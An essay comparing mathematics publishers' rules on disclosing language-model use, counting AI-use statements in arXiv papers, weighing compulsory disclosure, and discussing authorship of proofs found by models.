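LMS journals do not require authors to disclose the use of a language model for light editing. MSP also lets authors use AI for light editing without acknowledgement, and De Gruyter Brill exempts simple proofreading and copy-editing from disclosure. According to BioRender's summary, SIAM asks for a simple acknowledgement when a tool has corrected spelling, grammar or general style, and its detailed requirements apply to all other uses.

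Springer Nature's current guidance is that authors should declare AI-assisted copy editing. In March 2026 they did not need to, according to Enago's *Springer AI Guidelines* (2026), a summary by a company that sells editing services. For green uses, the August framework says only that disclosure "enhances trust and transparency". An author who remembers the old exemption, or who reads only the framework, could easily leave out the declaration in good faith.

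Elsevier does not require authors to disclose basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation, or features of specialist assistive technology that disabled authors use only for accessibility. Authors must disclose translation and substantive changes to sentence structure or to the organisation of a passage. Someone who knows both languages and the subject should check any translation. Cambridge's instructions exempt basic language checking and the adoption of single words or brief phrases. However, Enago's *Cambridge University Press AI Guidelines* quotes the publisher as saying that authors should declare "more advanced tools" for checking or improving language. Nearly any language model is more advanced than a spell-checker, so Cambridge's exemption may cover less than its instructions suggest.

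These thresholds are hard to apply because the same request to improve a paragraph's English may lead the model to move a comma or rewrite three sentences. The author has to compare the edited paragraph with the original to learn which policy applies. PRIMUS, a Taylor & Francis journal on undergraduate mathematics teaching, avoids the problem by asking authors to acknowledge tools such as Grammarly and to say how they used them.

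Polishing carries a further risk in mathematics, because a model that reorders clauses for elegance can change the theorem. "There is a constant $c$ such that, for every $n$, the bound holds" is a stronger claim than "for every $n$ there is a constant $c$ such that the bound holds", because it requires one constant to work for all $n$ instead of letting $c$ depend on $n$. The author is responsible for such a change even if the publisher doesn't require language edits to be declared.

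### Where the statement goes, and how much it contains

The LMS requires authors to name the tool and describe how they used it, either at the relevant point in the paper or in the acknowledgements, and the journal may ask for more information. The *Annals* doesn't ask for the tool's name or specify where the statement should go. MSP requires only that authors acknowledge the help, so an author in its *Pacific Journal* could apparently comply with one sentence of thanks at the end.

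Elsevier provides a template for disclosing the use of a language model in manuscript preparation. It has blanks for the tool and the reason for using it, followed by a promise that the authors reviewed the content and take full responsibility. The statement goes immediately before the references and appears in the published article. The template is quick to fill in, but an author could complete it with a reason as vague as "in order to improve the manuscript", which would tell a reader almost nothing.

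Elsevier requires much more when authors use a language model for research. They must describe the tool reproducibly, including its version and developer. This requirement suits software that gives the same output for the same input. A language model may answer the same question differently an hour later, and the company that runs it may withdraw it within a year. Since readers can check a proof without rerunning the model, the description mainly helps to show who had the idea.

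SIAM's requirements are the most detailed. BioRender reports that, for any use beyond simple polishing, authors must give the tool and version, the date, the exact method (such as the prompt), the content that the tool changed or generated, and where possible the code or data needed to reproduce the results. SIAM last updated the policy in October 2023, and its example is a single use of GPT-4 on one day that September. An author who discusses a problem with a model for three weeks in 2026 may have several hundred prompts, some several pages long and most useless. These would be impractical to print in the acknowledgements, and a supplementary file seems the obvious solution, but the author would have to ask the editor whether it is enough.

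Cambridge also has a long list, which includes the version of the tool, the dates of use, how others can get access to it, and any competing interests that arise from its ownership. The last item is now relevant to mathematicians who work for an AI company and publish a theorem found with the company's model, because they have an interest in the model looking good.

Springer Nature asks authors to report the versions of the AI tools they used, the dates of use, the prompts and the extent of the AI's contribution. Authors who used AI in the research itself should describe this in the Methods section or an equivalent, and a statement at the end of the paper should direct readers there. Since most mathematics papers have no Methods section, the equivalent would be a paragraph in the introduction or a remark beside the relevant lemma.

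*On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) opens with an example of what a careful author discloses voluntarily. Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who wants journals to make detailed disclosure compulsory, names the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and lists what he used it for, down to reminding him of words when he could recall only their definitions. He adds that all of the writing is human. This statement would comfortably satisfy the LMS, but not SIAM or Cambridge, because it has no dates. SIAM would also want the prompts.

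### What authors may not do, and the terms of the tool

Disclosure doesn't make every use acceptable. MSP bars papers "largely created by AI", and De Gruyter Brill does not accept papers generated by AI. The *Annals* has no such limit. A mathematician who takes a complete proof from a model, checks it, describes the model's role and takes full responsibility for the proof could submit the result to the *Annals* but perhaps not to MSP's *Pacific Journal*. MSP doesn't define "largely". If a model supplies one page of a forty-page paper, and that page contains the only new idea, whether the paper was "largely created by AI" depends on whether one counts pages or new ideas.

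At LMS journals the editor and the Society make the final decision on whether a use of a language model is appropriate, and at SIAM the editor does. Springer Nature tells editors to apply "proportional, risk-based judgement". Relying on judgement is more flexible than a ban, but an author can't be sure before submitting that a use will be accepted, and two editors may reasonably disagree.

Publishers also differ on using models to survey earlier work. Elsevier lists summarising the literature among appropriate uses, provided that the author checks every source. The PRIMUS board calls it inappropriate to have a model generate a literature review, because models have invented citations and misdescribed real articles. The board wrote this in August 2025, and models have improved since, but they may still make these errors.

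Attribution rules are harder to satisfy than disclosure rules. LMS authors must cite any supporting work on which the AI's output depends, but they usually cannot find out from the model which papers its suggestion came from, and they may not recognise the sources themselves. The European Mathematical Society, which owns EMS Press, recommends its Code of Practice to all authors and publishers of mathematics. The Code includes a similar duty for every result, however the author found it. PRIMUS authors should also state that they have checked the model's content for unattributed work by others. The Leiden Declaration suggests that authors who cannot trace an idea should say so. Adding this to the LMS rule would make the rule easier to follow honestly.

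Several publishers address what a tool's provider may do with a manuscript. LMS authors must confirm that the tool's terms do not claim ownership of their content or limit its use. Elsevier goes further and says authors should grant the provider only the right to use their material to provide the service, which excludes training a model on it. A mathematician who pastes a draft into a free chatbot that trains on conversations may break this rule, even if the AI-use statement fully discloses the chatbot's use. De Gruyter Brill tells authors to assume by default that the provider can store and train on whatever they enter, and advises them to choose tools that let them switch this off.

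Few mathematicians read terms of service, and those who do may not be able to tell whether a clause would cause trouble with a publisher. The university contracts that Alfes and her colleagues recommend would help.

### The rules side by side

| Rules | What authors must report | Where | How much detail | Is language use exempt? | Who decides what is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Mathematical Society (COPE's 2023 text) | AI in writing, images, or data collection and analysis | Materials and Methods or similar section | Tool and how they used it | No | Nobody named |
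| London Mathematical Society | Any use | Relevant point in the paper, or acknowledgements | Tool and how they used it; more on request | No | Editor and Society |
| Annals of Mathematics | A statement in every manuscript | No fixed place | Each idea or proof from a model, and its location | No exemption, but no detail required | Nobody named |
| SIAM, according to BioRender | Any use | Acknowledgements | Tool, version, date, prompt, affected content; code or data where possible | Simple acknowledgement is enough | Editor |
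| MSP, in the Pacific Journal of Mathematics | Help with arguments or citations | No fixed place | No minimum | Yes, for light editing | Nobody named |
| Springer Nature | Any use | Methods or equivalent, and a statement at the end | Version, dates, prompts, extent of use | No, since the 2026 change | Editors, according to risk |
| Elsevier | Use in preparing the manuscript or in the research | Statement before the references; Methods for research use | Tool, purpose and oversight; version and developer for research use | Yes, for basic checks | Nobody named; editors may ask for records |
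| Cambridge University Press | Generated text or images, translation, analysis of data or other materials | Acknowledgements or footnote; Methods; captions | Tool, version, dates, access, full description | Yes, for basic checks and brief phrases | Nobody named; the editorial office advises on what to declare |
| De Gruyter Brill | Significant contributions, and use in design or methodology | Acknowledgements for design or methodology | Clear description | Yes, for proofreading and copy-editing | Nobody named |

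### One paper under eight policies

Suppose a mathematician is the sole author of a paper and used a language model to help with it. Lemma 3 states that two properties of a sequence, (a) and (b), are equivalent. The model suggested the lemma and proved that (a) implies (b). She proved the converse, checked the model's proof and rewrote it in her own words. The model also found two papers, which she has read and cites, and polished the English throughout.

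| Rules | Suggesting Lemma 3 | Proving half of it | Finding two references | Polishing the English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMS | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Report |
| LMS | Report | Report | Report | Report |
| *Annals* | Describe and locate | Describe and locate | Unclear | Unclear |
| SIAM | Report in detail | Report in detail | Report in detail | Acknowledge briefly |
| MSP | Acknowledge | Acknowledge | Acknowledge | Exempt if light |
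| Springer Nature | Report | Report | Report | Report |
| Elsevier | Report, place unclear | Report in Methods | Report | Exempt if basic |
| Cambridge | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Exempt if basic |

Under the AMS rule, her only definite duty is to report the polishing. If she had pasted the model's half of the proof into the paper, she would also have to report that, because the tool would have helped to write the manuscript. She rewrote it instead, so it is unclear whether she must report the model's help, even though the mathematics is the same. She should report it anyway, since the AMS text sets no minimum amount of help for a disclosure. A footnote at Lemma 3 would be a reasonable "similar section".

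The LMS clearly requires her to name the model and list all four uses, either at the lemma or in the acknowledgements. Attribution is harder. If the model's argument is a variation on one in a 1987 paper that appeared in neither her prompts nor the model's output, she should cite that paper, but she has to find it first.

For the *Annals*, she writes that a model proposed Lemma 3 and proved that (a) implies (b), and gives the place in the proof. Suggesting a statement surely counts as contributing "an idea", because choosing the right lemma is often the hard part. The rule doesn't specify whether she should mention the model's help with the references or the English, since neither is an idea or a proof, but she is responsible for the accuracy of her citations. If she mentioned only the lemma, she would follow the detailed instruction, but a reader might think the model did nothing else. She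 could avoid this by adding a clause about the references and another about the English.

The *Pacific Journal* requires her to acknowledge the model's help with the lemma and the citations. Authors there also attest that at least one of them has "read and absorbed" every document in the bibliography, so she could not cite a paper based only on a model's summary. Light polishing needs no acknowledgement, but polishing "throughout" may not count as light. The bar on papers largely created by AI shouldn't affect her if Lemma 3 is one step among many. If the main theorem follows from Lemma 3 in two lines, she should write to the editor before submitting.

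SIAM would want the model's version, the dates, the prompts that led to the lemma and its proof, and the specific content that the tool generated. That content is hard to specify because she rewrote the proof, so the argument is the model's but none of its sentences survive. She could identify the argument and say that the wording is hers. She would also need to document the references, because the policy lists citations among the content to document. A simple acknowledgement is enough for help with the English.

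Under Elsevier's rules, her account of using the model belongs in two places. The statement before the references covers the two papers, because authors must declare tools that they used to select or generate references. It also covers the English if the model restructured her sentences. The model's half of the proof belongs in the Methods section, but her paper doesn't have one. The suggestion of Lemma 3 could go in either place, depending on whether she got it while "generating ideas" for the manuscript or while doing research. She could describe all the model's mathematical contributions in a remark beside the lemma and mention that remark in the statement, which should satisfy any sensible editor.

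Springer Nature's rules are similar, but she must also declare even light polishing. If she concealed the model's half of the proof and an editor considered it core research reasoning, she would move from amber to red. Cambridge's rules on the mathematics leave her as unsure as the AMS's do. But Cambridge invites authors who are in doubt to ask the journal's editorial office, and its general policy suggests declaring everything.

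One statement could meet most of these demands:

> I used Model X, version 2, through my university's account, between 3 and 24 March 2026. It proposed Lemma 3 and proved that (a) implies (b), in the first paragraph of the proof. I checked and rewrote that argument, and proved the converse myself. I searched for an earlier source of the lemma and found none. The model also found references 7 and 12, which I have read, and edited the English throughout. The prompts are in a supplementary file. I take full responsibility for the paper.

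That is about 90 words, and it would show a referee which half of Lemma 3 to check most carefully. For Elsevier and Springer Nature, she would have to split it between the two required places. She would also need to check the tool's terms.

She can write such a statement only if she has kept the information. Elsevier advises authors to save logs, prompts, outputs and evidence of how they reviewed them, and editors may ask to see this documentation. De Gruyter Brill tells authors to document their use from the start, but also suggests choosing tools that let them delete their chat history. A cautious author would save a private copy before deleting it. Mathematicians often send a rejected paper to a second or third journal, and the next one may ask for more information. If the *Annals* rejects her paper in the autumn and she tries a SIAM journal, the location of the model's proof will no longer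 be enough, and she will need the prompts from March.

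## How many papers disclose AI use, and should disclosure be compulsory?

Preprints usually go online before any journal has applied its rules to them, so they give a rough idea of what mathematicians disclose without being asked by an editor. Counts made in 2026 differ, partly because the numbers were rising from month to month.

### One week on arXiv

De Bie (2026), a professor at Ghent University, counted AI-use statements by hand for *On AI statements in mathematics papers*. He opened every new paper that appeared from Monday 14 to Friday 18 September 2026 in the two arXiv categories closest to his own research: classical analysis, which includes ordinary differential equations, and representation theory, which studies symmetry using matrices. Including papers cross-listed from other categories, he checked 152 papers by around 300 authors.

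| | Papers | No statement | States that no AI was used | Language use only | Mathematical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical analysis | 76 | 42 | 2 | 4 | 28 |
| Representation theory | 76 | 43 | 4 | 4 | 25 |
| Both | 152 | 85 | 6 | 8 | 53 |
| Share of all papers | 100% | 55.9% | 3.9% | 5.3% | 34.9% |

Of the 67 papers with a statement, 53 report mathematical use, which is 79%. That figure doesn't carry over to the other 85 papers, because an author who used no model has little reason to write a statement at all. Suppose every statement is true, and let $s$ be the share of silent papers whose authors made mathematical use of a model. Then the share among all 152 papers is

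$$\frac{53 + 85s}{152}$$

which is 35% if none of the silent authors did so and 91% if all of them did. If one in five did, it is 46%, and if half did, 63%. Nothing in the count fixes $s$. Authors with nothing to report pull it down, and authors who are hiding something push it up. De Bie thinks that a third of papers probably underestimates actual use, which seems safe, since few people would claim a model's help that they never had.

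The sample covers only five days and two fields. Even if it were a random draw from the year's papers, the 35% would have a margin of error of seven or eight percentage points. The week also came just after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which may have made some authors more willing to disclose AI use or more nervous about it. De Bie classified the statements himself, and he warns that some are ambiguous. "Proofreading", for example, may mean checking the English or checking the mathematics. He published the full list, so readers can check his classifications.

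For each of the 152 papers, De Bie then wrote to the authors. He thanked those who had included a statement, sometimes suggesting improvements, and asked the rest to add one, even if they had used no AI. He had planned to go on for two weeks but gave up after one because the correspondence took so long. By mid-October he had 33 replies, including some that a model had evidently written. Several authors promised to add a statement when they revised their papers, so at least some statements were missing because of neglect or habit. The replies can't be used to estimate $s$, though, because people who answer a letter about AI use are unlikely to be typical of those who don't.

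### Larger counts, in mathematics and elsewhere

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) covered far more papers in less detail. It used a language model to fill in a questionnaire about each of the 32,944 papers posted to arXiv's mathematics categories between 1 March and 20 August 2026, with a quotation from the paper to support every answer. The model identified 3,575 papers (11%) that disclose AI use. Of these, 1,712 describe what Jin and colleagues call substantive use, which includes constructing proofs, formulating problems, formalising or verifying arguments, and other help with the research itself, but not coding, computation or literature searches.

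The share of papers reporting some use of AI rose from 4.75% in March to 24.14% in the first twenty days of August, and the share reporting substantive use rose from 1.39% to 14.09%. Among papers that disclosed AI use, 29% reported substantive use in March and 58% did in August. That shift could come from greater use of models for mathematics or from greater willingness to admit it, and the data don't separate the two. More openness about using AI to polish English could not explain it.

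For the whole period, Jin and colleagues found substantive use in 7.9% of papers in classical analysis and 5.6% in representation theory. De Bie found mathematical use in 37% and 33%. His papers are later, which must explain part of the gap. His category also appears to be wider, and he included cross-listed papers, whereas their figures for each field cover only papers with that field as their primary listing. The language model they used may also miss statements that a mathematician would notice, and volunteers were still checking its answers by hand when the paper appeared. Their count is larger and more useful for comparing fields. Substantive use ranged from about 2% in partial differential equations to 13% in metric geometry, so De Bie could have found different rates if he had spent his week on two other fields.

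All these figures measure disclosed use, and actual use is probably more common. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs, mostly in the United States, between 17 September and 8 October, and 227 (85%) named at least one task for which they used AI. The three organisers, who are at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, call the survey an informal temperature check. It spread by email lists and word of mouth, and a task could be as minor as exploring the literature, so the 85% isn't comparable with De Bie's 35%.

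Other researchers estimate use by tracking words that models favour, such as "delve". Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) used this kind of method to estimate that models had modified up to 9% of the text in mathematics papers by September 2024. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimates that the share of such papers in astronomy rose from 20% in 2024 to 87% in the first half of 2026. But the method counts an author who ran one section through a model for grammar, and misses one who took a proof from a model and wrote it up alone, which is the use that matters most in mathematics.

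Outside mathematics, authors seem much more likely to disclose AI use when someone asks them to. Grove's *Fear of stigma blamed*, in Times Higher Education, reported on a study in which 0.1% of papers declared AI use. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found statements in 1.1% of engineering articles from 2024 and 3.7% of those from 2025, in a sample of 1.8 million. Most of the statements came from Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration. Computer scientists disclose much more often. Mohapatra and Pruthi's *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found statements in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference that encouraged a separate section on AI use. At EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference where authors could answer in a checklist instead, 40% of accepted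 papers had a statement.

Asking authors to disclose AI use produces statements, but not necessarily informative ones. The same two researchers found one statement, word for word, in 95 unrelated ICLR submissions. According to the statement, the model only improved the language and had no part in the ideas. That may have been true of all 95 papers, but the statement wasn't written specifically for any of them. An AI detector, which estimates whether a model wrote a text, classed the statement itself as AI-generated.

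### Why make it compulsory?

Kretschmer began to favour compulsory, detailed disclosure statements after reviewing for the algorithms conference SODA 2027, where experts gave good scores to a paper with polished opening pages and empty later proofs. Referees have limited time, so they check only parts of a paper. If they know that a model wrote the proofs in the second half, they can start there. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* also lists disclosure as one way to make referees' work easier.

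One objection to compulsory disclosure is that anyone willing to submit a paper without reading it will also lie about how it was produced. Kretschmer's experience supports this. The conference already required disclosure, but he thought the rule so vague that it was "effectively useless", and he says that few authors who broke it faced any discipline. Even well-intentioned authors mostly wrote too little to help him. A compulsory rule is therefore likely to work best on authors who are honest but busy. The promises De Bie obtained with a polite email suggest that there are quite a few of them, and a submission form that requires a statement would reach them with less effort.

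Compulsory disclosure would also help people who unknowingly compete with someone using a model. One respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues had lost a moderate result to a group that used AI, and said it was, as usual, hard to tell how much they had used it. The same respondent had written up AI-discovered proofs in a couple of papers and called those papers good for a CV, "but I am not proud of them". A hiring committee reading that CV could tell those papers from the rest only if they included a disclosure.

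Disclosure also gives authors some protection. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that if an AI detector flags a paper by mistake, a statement the author made beforehand is evidence of what they did.

### Stigma, and the evidence on trust

*The Disclosure Tax* (2026), an essay on the website of the mathematics department at Washington University in St. Louis, describes colleagues who use AI every day and recommend it to others, yet hesitate to mention it in their papers. They fear that readers will think the idea wasn't theirs, not that a referee will think the proof is wrong. Nobody rewards disclosure, and a sceptical referee may hold it against an author, so each author does best to let somebody else disclose first.

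This explains why voluntary disclosure may stall, but it is a weak argument against a general rule. According to the essay, disclosure would hardly disadvantage anyone if everybody did it, about as little as citing a software package does. Under a rule that covers everyone, no author has to choose whether to go first. Some disadvantage would remain because statements would still differ. Readers used to seeing a statement in every paper would start to notice whose lemmas came from a model.

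Experiments suggest the fear is reasonable. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 preregistered experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use lowered trust because people saw the work as less legitimate. Trust fell even among participants who already suspected AI was involved. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites earlier research in which the drop was smaller among people with a favourable view of AI. It also describes an earlier experiment in which disclosure did not lower readers' trust in the text but made them think its creator was less qualified and less hard-working, which is close to what the mathematicians in the essay fear.

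*LLM or Human?* also reports a new experiment with research summaries, with results more favourable to disclosure. According to Mohapatra and Pruthi, readers rated abstracts labelled as written by a person and edited by a model highest for clarity. They rated abstracts labelled as entirely a model's work lowest for quality and trust. Without a statement, readers speculated about where the text came from, while a statement settled their suspicions and made them trust the text more. The penalty for disclosure therefore seems to depend on how much the model did, and omitting a statement also seems to reduce trust once readers expect AI everywhere.

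AI reviewers can show a similar bias. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) tested six of them on identical papers with different AI-use statements, using ICLR's review form. All six gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done all the work. For three of the six, a statement that an AI research agent had done the work lowered ratings by a statistically significant amount. In a simulation where one AI reviewer decides and only one paper discloses such use, those lower ratings led to the rejection of 8 to 18% of the papers that would otherwise have been accepted. That is a serious penalty for honesty, though the simulation is close to a worst case.

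None of these experiments had mathematicians judging proofs. A referee who can follow an argument line by line has less need to trust its author than someone reading a news story. But editors often decide quickly whether a result is important enough to send to referees, and committees compare candidates whose papers they haven't read. The penalty is more likely to affect these decisions. An editor could tell referees that disclosed AI use is not in itself a reason to reject a paper, which would be easy and might help.

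### Who bears the burden?

Compulsory disclosure of language help may affect non-native English speakers more than native speakers, who may never need a model to correct a sentence. Alice Barbora Tumpach, in Proofs and Prompts' *What AI can do for math* (2026), begins by disclosing that English isn't her native language and that she used a basic language model to correct her grammar. If a rule requires that disclosure in a submitted paper, a referee learns something about the author that has no bearing on the proof. Mohapatra and Pruthi worry that this could reinforce existing bias against non-native speakers, and suggest hiding disclosures of language help during review. A journal could also make disclosure of language help optional. Either change addresses the concern without withholding much that referees need, because they rarely need to know who corrected the grammar. Translation is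 a harder case, since a mistranslated condition can alter a theorem.

The cost of AI subscriptions creates another inequality. Brandenberger and colleagues asked respondents about paying for them, and 62% of the 181 who answered paid out of their own pocket. Departments or universities paid for 23%, advisers or research groups paid for 20%, and 12% had free access from an AI company. Some respondents ticked more than one source. One feared that the job market would become a class struggle between people who can afford the most powerful models and people who can't.

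Here compulsory disclosure seems more likely to help disadvantaged authors than to hurt them, because well-equipped authors have more to report. Tumpach would go further and have every mathematics paper include a "resources disclosure" that lists what the author had to work with. In her own, she mentions a temporary position and the lack of a professional AI account. Readers could then judge a paper in light of the resources behind it. The idea is generous, but making it compulsory would force people to publish details of their employment that they may prefer to keep private. Requiring them to report only their access to models and any company support would keep much of the benefit.

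### Calculators and conversations

Mathematicians don't normally say which computer algebra system checked an integral or which colleague listened to an early idea. They write "by a direct but tedious computation" and expect readers to believe them. *The Disclosure Tax* infers from this that mathematicians have only ever disclosed what affects how a reader should evaluate the result. On this view, they needn't disclose using a language model either, because a proof can be checked whatever its origin.

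The essay itself provides part of the answer. Anyone can rerun a computation and compare the output with the claim, but nobody can rerun "AI helped us think through the argument". The comparison with a coffee conversation is an even weaker justification for silence, because a colleague who proposed the key lemma would expect at least thanks, and possibly co-authorship. An author who treats the model like a colleague therefore has to mention it. Max Lieblich, whose essay Torres summarised, accepts this, although he objects to the word "disclose".

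Referees often check only part of a proof, even though in principle the proof contains everything needed to verify it. Formal proof could change this. Once Lean has accepted a proof and a person has confirmed that the formal statement is the right one, the theorem is correct whether or not a model found the argument, and referees mostly no longer need to know where to look for errors. Questions of credit and company influence remain and may justify a short compulsory statement, but they don't justify as much detail. Few papers have been formally checked in this way so far. Jin and colleagues counted 32,944 papers, of which 427 reported using AI for formalisation or verification of any kind.

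### Vague rules and unnamed models

Authors can't comply with a rule if they don't know what it covers. A commenter on Grove's article had used voice-recognition software for years because of a disability, and pointed out that both this software and spell-checkers are forms of AI. Bradford, writing in The Scientist, quotes a critic, Glynn, who wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing" because it has no clear boundary. Removing the exemption would make the rule clearer, but non-native speakers would lose the protection it gives them.

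Mohapatra and Pruthi prefer rules that depend on the task. They asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary disclosure is for each of 21 tasks, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). The average score was 3.54 for proposing new hypotheses, 2.46 for finding relevant literature, and also below 2.5 for polishing the language. Respondents wanted disclosure more when the human had contributed little and had checked the output loosely. Actual disclosure statements follow almost the opposite pattern. At ICLR, 96.5% of them reported using AI to edit the paper, a task for which respondents thought disclosure rarely necessary. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest making disclosure mandatory for tasks that score at least 3.5, recommended from 2.5 to 3.5, and optional below that, with each venue running its own survey to set the list.

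A mathematics journal would need a different list, since mathematicians don't use synthetic data to prove lemmas. It might make disclosure compulsory for any statement, construction or proof that came from a model and for any proof that a model checked, and optional for help with language. Some cases would still be hard to classify. For example, an author might ask a model to refute a conjecture, be encouraged when it fails after a week, and then prove the conjecture alone. The model influenced the research but left nothing in the paper for a referee to check, so a sensible rule would let the author decide whether to disclose it. The objections about vagueness and language apply much less to a compulsory rule with a narrow list like this than to a demand to report all AI use.

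De Bie met several authors who were willing to disclose AI use but explicitly refused to name the model. One referred him to a long footnote on the subject in a preprint. They may have been reluctant to give AI companies free publicity. In the count by Jin and colleagues, 60% of the papers that disclose AI use mention OpenAI's models and 22% mention Anthropic's.

The refusal to name the model does less harm than it might seem. Fewer than half of the computer scientists surveyed by Mohapatra and Pruthi thought a disclosure statement should name the model, and a referee gains more from knowing that a model proved Lemma 3 than from knowing which model it was. Still, models differ in reliability, and a later reader who learns that one version made a certain kind of mistake would want to know which papers relied on it. The name matters most when the company behind the model has paid or otherwise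 favoured the author, because leaving it out then conceals a conflict of interest. An author with no such ties who objects to advertising the model could give its name to the editor in confidence.

### What a useful statement contains

De Bie advises authors to name the models, say which section, theorem or lemma each one affected, and explain in what capacity, such as exploring, proving or reviewing. He also advises them to always report financial support from an AI company or priority access to a model. Of the computer scientists in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey, 62% also wanted to know how people had supervised or checked the work, and 71% wanted authors to accept responsibility for it. Only 23% of the ICLR statements and 2% of those at EMNLP included an acceptance of responsibility. Promising to take responsibility adds nothing to an author's duties, so a description of the checks is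 more useful.

*Maximally Spread Out Measures and Implications for Phase Transitions in Approximation Theory* (2026) has a good disclosure statement. It says that Google's Gemini suggested the construction of a particular convex set in Appendix D and that the authors heavily simplified it. Gemini gave no source, but when the authors later asked ChatGPT for related work, it returned a paper with a roughly similar example. They cite that paper and explain how their example differs. Readers can see where the idea enters the paper, who reworked it, and who else may deserve credit. The authors add that they had obtained their core results before April 2026, and that they independently verified and rewrote everything a model had influenced.

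Joint authors may use models differently. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (2026) discloses each author's use separately. Two authors asked models for proof strategies, one had a model check the proofs for mistakes, and another used no language model. This is slightly at odds with the mathematical custom of not dividing up joint work, but the statement divides only the use of tools, and it spares the fourth author questions about model use. It would be even better if it said which proofs began with a strategy suggested by a model.

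Here is a weak statement for an imaginary paper by two authors:

> We used AI tools to assist with parts of this work, including proofreading. We reviewed all output carefully and take full responsibility for the paper.

Every word of this could be true whether the model moved commas or proved the main theorem. "Proofreading" is ambiguous, "parts" could be anywhere, and the careful review might have been a single reading. The authors could paste it into their next paper unchanged. A strong statement for the same paper might read:

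> We used Model Y, version 3, between May and July 2026. When we asked whether Theorem 1.2 still holds for unbounded sets, the model produced the counterexample in Section 4. It also wrote the first proof of Lemma 5.3. We found an error in the second case, fixed it and rewrote the whole proof. Both of us then checked the lemma line by line, but we have not formalised it. Code posted with the paper confirms the numerical values in Section 4. We searched two databases and found a similar construction in reference 14, which treats only the plane. The remaining results and proofs are ours, and the model checked none of them. We also used the model to correct the English in the introduction. The model's developer gave one of us free access before its public release but no money, and did not see the paper before we posted it.

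A referee with one afternoon would start with the second case of Lemma 5.3, where the model has already made a mistake, and could spend less time on the numbers in Section 4. The sentence about early access matters if the paper praises the model or if the company later advertises the result. Readers still have to trust the authors, since no outsider can confirm that the model checked nothing else. But inventing a specific claim is riskier than inventing a vague one, because a saved chat or a co-author's memory can contradict it.

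A disclosure takes about 150 words, most of which authors could write in a few minutes if they had kept notes. Authors who used no model need only one sentence saying so, and six of the 152 papers from the week De Bie surveyed included one.

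## Who is the author of a proof that a model found?

Readers used to infer from a name under the title of a mathematics paper that this person had helped to find the result, understood the argument, and would answer for its mistakes. A model can now find the result. The people who submit the paper can disclose this in an AI-use statement, but that doesn't settle who should be listed as an author. Journals refuse to list the model, which settles the question only in part.

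### Finding, understanding and answering

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) sets out the traditional norm that authors should understand the argument of their paper, have verified it themselves, and take full responsibility for the paper's content. If the work is important, they also visit other institutions to explain it and answer questions. The norm doesn't include finding the result, presumably because humans used to find every theorem.

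The three roles sometimes fell to different people before language models. Joseph Liouville published Évariste Galois's main work on equations in 1846, 14 years after Galois died. Mathematicians credit Galois with the theory named after him, although he was not alive to answer for the published work. In a very long joint paper, an author may understand only some of the sections. But there was normally a person in each role. Now, as the advisory group points out, people can obtain a proof from a model without being able to understand it, verify it or take responsibility for it.

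The amount people contribute to a proof that a model finds also varies widely. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of AI agents, moved agents over from other problems when this one looked promising, and passed useful insights between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. By contrast, Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reports that nearly every paper in the company's October release came from one prompt to one agent. Someone who steers a search for four days has a claim to part of the discovery, while someone who only pastes in a known conjecture has hardly any.

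### What the accountability argument shows

COPE argues that a model can't be listed as an author because an author must be able to take responsibility for the work, and a model cannot. Years after publication, a reader may find a gap in the proof, or a colleague may show that the key idea was hers. Someone then has to reply or publish a correction, and if the paper was dishonest, they may lose their reputation or job. A model has no job to lose, and its developer may have withdrawn it by then.

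A model can explain a proof at any hour and can often repair a gap faster than a person, which covers much of what readers want from an author. But the penalty for errors also matters, because it gives people a reason to check before they publish, and it is hard to see what would have the same effect on a model.

Unlike a model, a company can publish corrections, and it loses reputation and perhaps money if it makes a false claim. Constantin reports that OpenAI promised to fix problems in its October papers quickly and to keep every earlier version public. The accountability argument therefore rules out the model as an author, but not its developer. However, a company can understand a proof only through particular employees, so a reader with a question about a step in the proof still needs a person's name.

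The argument shows who can be blamed for a proof, but does much less to show who deserves credit for it. Suppose a graduate student gives a model a one-sentence prompt, receives a proof, gets Lean to accept a formal version, and agrees to take responsibility for the proof. She is to blame if the formal version turns out to state the wrong theorem, but nothing she did makes her the discoverer.

Being responsible for errors in a proof does not by itself justify credit for discovering it. Mathematicians are used to "folklore", results that specialists know and nobody claims, so a theorem does not need a named discoverer. A better reason to credit the person responsible is that people who bear the risk should get the reward. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* treats credit for discovery and responsibility for correctness as the joint basis of merit in research.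 Linking them makes sense because people who could get credit without any risk would publish carelessly. But this reason supports rewarding the student for checking and vouching for the proof, which is useful work but a smaller achievement than discovering it.

Formal proof weakens the link further. Once Lean has accepted the student's proof, she is mainly responsible for making sure the formal statement matches the informal one, for the citations, and for describing honestly what she did. These duties matter, but she runs little risk of publishing a false theorem, so she earns less credit for taking that risk.

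The Leiden group's other reason for keeping credit with people is the human labour behind a model's result, and one of OpenAI's October papers illustrates it. The model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which was a major step towards the Riemann Hypothesis until the November proof overtook it. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. On that description, much of the credit belongs to the people who developed those methods. Citations can give them that credit, but authorship can't, because they didn't write the paper and may never have seen it.

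### Four ways to put names on a result

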